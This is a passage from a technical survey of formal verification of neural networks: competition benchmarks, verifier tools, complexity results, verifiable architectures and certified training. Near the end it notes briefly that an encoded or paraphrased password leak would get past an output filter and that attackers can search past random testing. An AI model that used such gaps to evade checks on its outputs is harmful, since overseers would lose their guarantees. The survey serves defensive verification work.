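| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes or less on average | 18 of 18 |
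| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision avoidance networks in 2017. Queries then took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools each solved every query within two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons decided. Success rates also depend on how the queries were selected. For the 100-class and 200-class image classifiers, the benchmark organisers removed images that a simple bound could verify, so success rates on unselected images would be higher.

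Verifiers also make mistakes. One benchmark has a hidden counterexample in each of its 50 queries. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but CORA wrongly reported 18 of the queries as safe, and NeuralSAT 12.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 queries about 553 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

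### Using more than one GPU

α,β-CROWN normally needs the whole network, and the numbers it computes along the way, to fit into the memory of one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading them over several GPUs, though they tested only two GPUs, with 48 GB each.

The first way divides the calculation itself. It bounded the output of a network with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 hidden neurons (about a billion weights), and cut the memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, however, it falls back on intervals for some neurons. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, this moved the bounds by up to 792, which makes them useless.

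The second way divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds stay the same, and peak memory for wide networks falls by 34 to 39%.

Neither figure includes branch and bound, where the weights use little of the memory. Every subproblem needs its own slopes α, and for the digit classifier these took up about 1.5 GB, compared with 1.5 MB for the weights, so dividing the weights saved no memory. The largest network in these tests of the complete verifier had about 95 MB of weights, and the initial bounds proved its property without any splits.

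### Transformers and recurrent networks

The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers with three attention heads each. They split a 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 or 16 patches, so their input sequences are very short. The property to verify is that the label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved this for 125 of the 200 queries and found no counterexample for the rest. Transformers are easier to handle when few inputs vary. Two other benchmarks include vision transformers but have only four or five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 81 of their queries.

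Attention uses softmax, which is not piecewise linear, so the verifier cannot finish by deciding which neurons are on. Instead, it splits the range of a value into shorter ranges, where straight lines fit the curve better. If the verifier succeeds, the property is proved. But as with sigmoid networks, it may run forever if the worst output exactly equals the limit, so the method is not strictly complete.

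For text, the competition covers only the final classifier, not the language model that first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The classifier is a network with 128 hidden neurons that, for example, recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. Each query is to check whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, because its list may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

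None of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 had a recurrent network that reads sequences, although α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT all accept such networks. One benchmark covers controllers in feedback loops, testing whether a proposed invariant holds for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN resolved all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine, so they may not hold for the machine itself if the model is inaccurate.

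### Whether hard instances are accidents

Current verifiers can handle small versions of the networks from the NP-hardness proofs. One benchmark uses similar gadgets to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved every instance in 2025.

Some trained networks are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 queries per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, about 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. These classifiers were trained with methods meant to make verification succeed, so hard queries are not confined to artificial networks.

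Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more neurons are undecided, without changing the function the network computes. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 queries in 2025.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* shows that small random changes to a network's weights do not, in general, make verification fast on average. Hard instances therefore need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights that a little noise would destroy. By contrast, the simplex method, on which Reluplex builds, can take exponential time on specially constructed linear programs, but small random changes to their numbers make it fast on average.

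In the theorem's noise model, an adversary first chooses the network. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and kept between −2 and 2. The verifier must always be correct for the noisy network, but its running time is measured only on average. The theorem rules out any verifier whose average running time is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ for every choice the adversary can make. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three incoming weights per neuron, with σ = $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. The theorem assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP.

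The proof again relies on Håstad's theorem, which makes it NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those with at least a tenth of the clauses false under every assignment. For a formula with m clauses, of which at least u are false under every assignment and exactly u under the best one, the largest output of the network is

$$\frac{m-u}{3}.$$

Without noise, the network's maximum output for a formula with 600 clauses is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 otherwise. The query is whether the output can exceed 190, so the noise would have to move the output by at least 10 to change the answer. Both this margin and the total effect of the noise grow with the number of clauses, but at this σ the effect averages about 5 or less for 600 clauses. With $m$ clauses, the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$, so a fast verifier for noisy networks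 would almost always solve the original 3-SAT problem.

The theorem leaves open whether much larger noise would help, and it does not apply to noise in the input region or the output limit. It also doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify, since the adversary still chooses the network. Fast algorithms may still exist for special cases, such as trained networks with a large margin.

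### Deployed language models

The largest network in these competitions, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Olmo Hybrid, the language model discussed earlier, has 7 billion, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and about 90,000 times as many as the vision transformers that α,β-CROWN verified. The queries differ even more. An image query covers small changes to one picture, whereas a requirement such as "never reveal this password" covers every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and methods that compute tight bounds around one picture would give bounds far too loose to be useful over all of them.

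When a complete check is infeasible, an auditor can narrow the question to a smaller set of inputs, such as prompts from a fixed template with only a few varying words, and check all of them. An incomplete verifier is also useful, because a successful bound is a full proof even if the tool answers "unknown" in other cases. Random testing gives a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 random inputs show no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs from the same source are faulty. This guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the faulty inputs. In the 2025 competition, SobolBox, which infers safety from sampled inputs, gave wrong answers to 403 of the 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers when the organisers allowed for small rounding errors in counterexamples.

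## Architectures restricted so that they can be verified

A designer can choose a network that is easier to verify instead of waiting for better verifiers. The aim is an auditable architecture, a class of networks for which a complete check of the relevant properties is practical at the sizes people use.

### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes several affine functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. The zigzag function used earlier to explain branch and bound, which rises from 0 to 1, falls to 0 and rises to 1 again, has the lattice form

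$$\max(\min(x,\, 2-x),\; x-2).$$

Every continuous piecewise linear function has such a form, so the restriction affects how one writes the network and not what it can compute.

The order of two affine functions can change only where they are equal. Here x and 2 − x cross at 1, 2 − x and x − 2 cross at 2, and x and x − 2 never cross. The order of the three functions is fixed between these points, so the network equals one of them on each interval. With more inputs, the crossings are hyperplanes. Ferlez and Shoukry check the regions between them one by one, as they do for networks with one hidden layer.

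N affine functions have at most N(N − 1)/2 crossings, which is 2,016 for N = 64. With two inputs, 2,016 lines produce at most about two million regions. With six inputs, the limit is about $9 \times 10^{16}$. The computation required is again polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs.

Ferlez and Shoukry point out that lattice networks can still encode 3-SAT if the number of inputs is unlimited. One encoding turns the clause "X or not Y or Z" into the group min(1 − x, y, 1 − z), with inputs between 0 and 1. The network outputs the largest of these minimums, which is below 1/3 only if every group contains a value below 1/3. Reading inputs below 1/3 as false and the others as true then satisfies every clause. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives the output 0 when true is entered as 1 and false as 0. Deciding whether the output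 can fall below a limit is therefore NP-hard, but deciding whether it can exceed a limit takes only one linear program per group, since all functions in some group must exceed the limit together.

Ferlez and Shoukry tested their algorithm on random lattice networks, 20 of each size, and the time needed to list the regions grew at almost exactly the same rate as the number of regions. They also tested whether such networks, used as controllers, keep a linear system inside a given set. None did, so the search usually stopped early when it found a counterexample. The times from this test therefore don't show how long a proof would take.

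A more specialised tool handles only specifications that bound each output separately. Comparing an output with a limit requires knowing only which affine functions lie above the limit, which takes N hyperplanes instead of N(N − 1)/2. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, report that the tool finished a set of synthetic lattice problems more than 400 times faster than its nearest competitor. But according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), it could enter only one benchmark in the 2023 competition.

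A lattice network may have to be much larger than a deep ReLU network that computes the same function. The deep network that folds an interval ten times has only 20 ReLU neurons, but an equivalent lattice network has to list all 1,024 straight pieces of the function. When the same affine function applies in several places, a lattice network saves space by storing it only once.

### Additive models

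A neural additive model is a sum of small networks, each of which takes a single feature as input. A credit model, for example, might add a score for income to a score for age. If each feature varies within its own range, the largest possible total is the sum of the largest individual scores, so a verifier can check each network separately. Because each network has only one input, this takes polynomial time for any fixed number of layers. However, the model cannot represent income mattering more at some ages than others.

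Allowing components that read two features is enough to make verification hard again. Take a graph, give each vertex v an input $x_v$ between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

$$\sum_{\text{edges } uv} |x_u - x_v|.$$

Each term needs two ReLU neurons. The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, its value is the number of edges between the vertices with input 0 and those with input 1. Finding the maximum is therefore the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard.

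*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) studies how hard it is, for these models, to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction when those features stay fixed and the others vary within a given distance. Without interactions, this takes only linearly many calls to a verifier. The paper proves that with interactions the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for general networks, even if each component reads at most a constant number of features.

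The problem becomes easier again if the interactions are sparse. Two features are linked if some component reads both. If every connected cluster has at most s features, for a fixed s, an algorithm again needs only linearly many calls, each of which still solves an NP-hard problem but only on one cluster.

Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The greedy method in the table starts with all features and removes them one at a time in a fixed order.

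| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, sparse pairs | Features in explanation, new / greedy | Mean time, new / greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 72.5% | 72.5% | 31% / 66% | 216 s / 3,064 s |
| HELOC (home credit) | 72.5% | 74.1% | 21% / 55% | 710 s / 2,991 s |
| Bike Sharing | 92.3% | 91.6% | 24% / 29% | 243 s / 582 s |
| California Housing | 88.9% | 87.8% | 16% / 17% | 50 s / 10 s |

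The last two columns are for the sparse models. Sparsity lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most in these four cases. On Bike Sharing, components that read four features raised accuracy to 93.0%, but the algorithm then had much more trouble finishing, although it had solved every case with up to three features.

For models with overlapping pairs, Refaeli and colleagues allow a shared feature to take a different value in each component. This can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it, so any explanation that passes is valid. In the graph example, the true maximum for a triangle is 2, but with separate copies each of the three terms can reach 1, which gives 3. Because of this overestimation, the method found the smallest explanations on only four of the nine datasets, although it was the fastest on eight.

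### Transformer programs

Another proposal replaces trained weights with a short program. Programs in the language C-RASP, which count earlier positions and compare the counts, can describe many of the tasks that transformers learn reliably. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, search for C-RASP programs that fit labelled examples. The search changes one rule at a time, keeps changes that reduce errors or shorten the program, and occasionally accepts a worse program to escape a local optimum.

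To verify a program, it is first translated into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. A count becomes a variable that goes up by 1 whenever its condition holds. An existing model checker, Kind 2, then tries to prove that the program accepts the same sequences as a reference program. If it finds a sequence on which the two differ, that sequence becomes a new example and the search continues.

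The tests covered 18 artificial languages, with 1,000 examples of up to 100 symbols and a limit of 300 seconds. From examples alone, the search found programs with perfect training accuracy for 13 languages. Its program for balanced brackets was right on 99.5% of held-out examples. With the reference program and the model checker, the search found provably correct programs for 15 languages, including balanced brackets, which took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. When the reference covered only part of the requirement and examples supplied the rest, the search succeeded for 11.

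C-RASP cannot express some simple tasks, such as checking whether the number of a's is even, and on such tasks the search stayed below 80% training accuracy. Satisfiability for C-RASP programs is also undecidable, so restricting models to C-RASP doesn't guarantee that verification finishes. The restriction still helps because the programs are small and existing model checkers can often handle them. The proof covers only the program, not a transformer trained on the same examples. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations into C-RASP start from idealised transformers, so they don't apply to ordinarily trained ones.

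### Training for certification

Certified training leaves the architecture alone and steers the weights towards values that make proofs easy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods build on interval bounds. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre μ and radius r, the outputs of its affine part lie in a box with centre and radius

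$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then applies to both ends of each interval. Training penalises the worst output that these bounds allow, as well as ordinary errors. According to *Position* (2025), methods of this kind long worked for few activations other than ReLU.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proves that the label stays correct under every allowed change.

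| Largest change per pixel | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | Plain interval bounds | 52.59% | 35.09% |

SABR applies interval bounds to a smaller box around a point where the network does badly. This helps for small changes, but for larger ones the original method is nearly as good. By 2021, ordinary training had exceeded 95% accuracy on this dataset, about 13 percentage points above the best network in the table. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field. Tuning on separate images gave worse results.

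The networks are comparatively quick to verify. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 unchanged, and for the SABR networks at 2/255 it reduced the total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours.

### What interval bounds can represent

Part of the lost accuracy might come from the bounds themselves. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) shows that for every continuous function and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends this result to other activations but proves that no efficient method can construct such networks in general.

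Exact bounds are often impossible. Suppose a network should give a positive output at 0 and negative outputs at −2 and 2. The function

$$1 - \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

does this, and it is positive for every x strictly between −1 and 1. For inputs from −0.9 to 0.9 the true minimum is 0.1. Interval bounds treat the two ReLUs as independent, so they allow both to reach 0.9 and give a minimum of −0.8.

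Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network of any shape avoids this problem completely. The label around each of the three points should be provably stable for every radius below 1, but for any given network, interval bounds fail at some such radius. The approximation theorem still provides networks that work up to any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99.

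Their theorem for a single hidden layer is more restrictive. If points lie two units apart and their labels alternate, interval bounds cannot prove any such network robust at radius α on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is nine points at radius 1/2. One hidden layer can robustly classify any number of these points if interval bounds do not have to prove the robustness.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) examine tighter bounds in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Linear relaxation can be exact for convex piecewise linear functions of one input, such as |x|. With two inputs, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can be exact for max(x, y), however one builds that function from ReLUs. Tighter bounds have also given worse results in training, because they make the loss harder to optimise.

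These theorems concern a single pass through the network. In the example above, splitting the interval at 0 immediately gives the exact minimum of 0.1. The theorems also don't show how much of the 13-point loss comes from the bounds and how much from the training.

Monotone networks are easy to verify over a box of inputs. If all weights in a ReLU network are non-negative, raising an input never lowers an output, so evaluating the network at the box's lowest and highest corners gives the exact range of each output. Such a network is suitable only for monotone tasks.

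### Design rules and their support

The complexity results suggest several rules for designers, but theorems support only some of them.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Limit the context length and state the limit | Theorems: at log precision, satisfiability falls from undecidable to NP for recurrent networks, averaging transformers and state space models |
| Fix the precision and verify that arithmetic | Theorems: satisfiability becomes decidable for the same sequence models |
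| Prefer gates that don't depend on the input | Only a missing hardness proof, and a direct reduction fills the gap |
| Avoid mechanisms that encode large counters | A theorem for recurrent networks with added attention heads; for pure transformers, mostly missing hardness proofs |
| Keep specifications linear | Theorems only for bit widths supplied separately in binary, with a gap in the proof for linear specifications |

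A length limit helps only if the deployed system enforces it, for instance by rejecting longer inputs. The limit must also cover any tokens the model writes as working memory. The NP bound depends on the total number of positions, so a limit of a million tokens still leaves an enormous search. Short attention windows can help further, as in the polynomial-time cases that Feng and Stiller identify.

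Attention also has to use fixed precision and a fixed order of additions. Fixed precision doesn't lower the complexity class of verification for feedforward ReLU networks. Verifying the chip's arithmetic is still useful because a property proved for the network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on the chip.

There is no worst-case reason to prefer input-independent gates in fixed-precision state space models, since satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of gate.

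The advice about counters is more promising but less developed. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest it as a research direction but do not identify a practical class of transformers. Leaving nearest-match heads out of a fixed-precision recurrent network provably makes verification easier, but restricting a transformer's heads to the farthest match may not.

For quantised feedforward networks with a built-in bit width, using linear specifications instead of bit-vector ones doesn't lower the complexity class of verification. A designer gains more by avoiding questions such as whether one patch works on every image. A narrower specification can also save time within a complexity class, as the lattice tool shows.

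### Easier networks may have to be larger

Complexity theory measures the time and memory that verification needs relative to the size of the model, so a class that is easier to verify may need a much larger model for the same behaviour. Ferlez and Shoukry give the example of the deep folding network and its lattice version. Another example is fixed-precision recurrent networks, which for some languages have to be exponentially larger than transformers with nearest-match heads. For those languages, memory polynomial in the size of the recurrent network is exponential in the size of the transformer, so the recurrent network loses its advantage in verification.

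This is partly unavoidable. If a fast translation could turn every such transformer into an equivalent fixed-precision recurrent network, one could solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem with polynomial memory, which is provably impossible. The same argument applies to any two classes of networks whose verification problems have provably different complexity.

The proofs of these size gaps use artificial languages. Nobody trains a model to check stacked counters, for example, and on ordinary data a restricted model may need no extra size. However, the hardness proofs use the same languages. If these languages are irrelevant in practice, the unrestricted network may also be easy enough to verify, which would weaken the case for restricting it.

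Experiments could settle this for a given task by training restricted and unrestricted networks to the same accuracy and comparing the total time needed to verify them. The experiments above don't do this. Ferlez and colleagues used synthetic lattice networks, Refaeli and colleagues compared algorithms on the same model, and certified training lowers accuracy.

### Requirements that nobody can state

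For language models, the main obstacle may be specifying the property to verify, rather than the architecture. Jiang and colleagues note that even robustness, the standard property for image classifiers, still lacks the right formulation for models that read sequences. They suggest measuring changes by the number of differing positions or by edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions, but neither measure tracks meaning. Removing "not" from "do not delete the file" is a single edit that should completely change the model's response, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing what the response should be.

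A simple filter can enforce some easily stated requirements, whatever the network's architecture. For example, it can ensure that the output never contains a certain password by blocking any output that does. (An encoded or paraphrased leak would get past the filter, but the formal requirement doesn't cover such leaks either.) Verification adds more when a filter isn't enough. A controller must always issue an acceptable command, so blocking a bad one does not solve the problem. Checking fairness requires comparing two runs of a network, so a filter with access to only one of them cannot do it.
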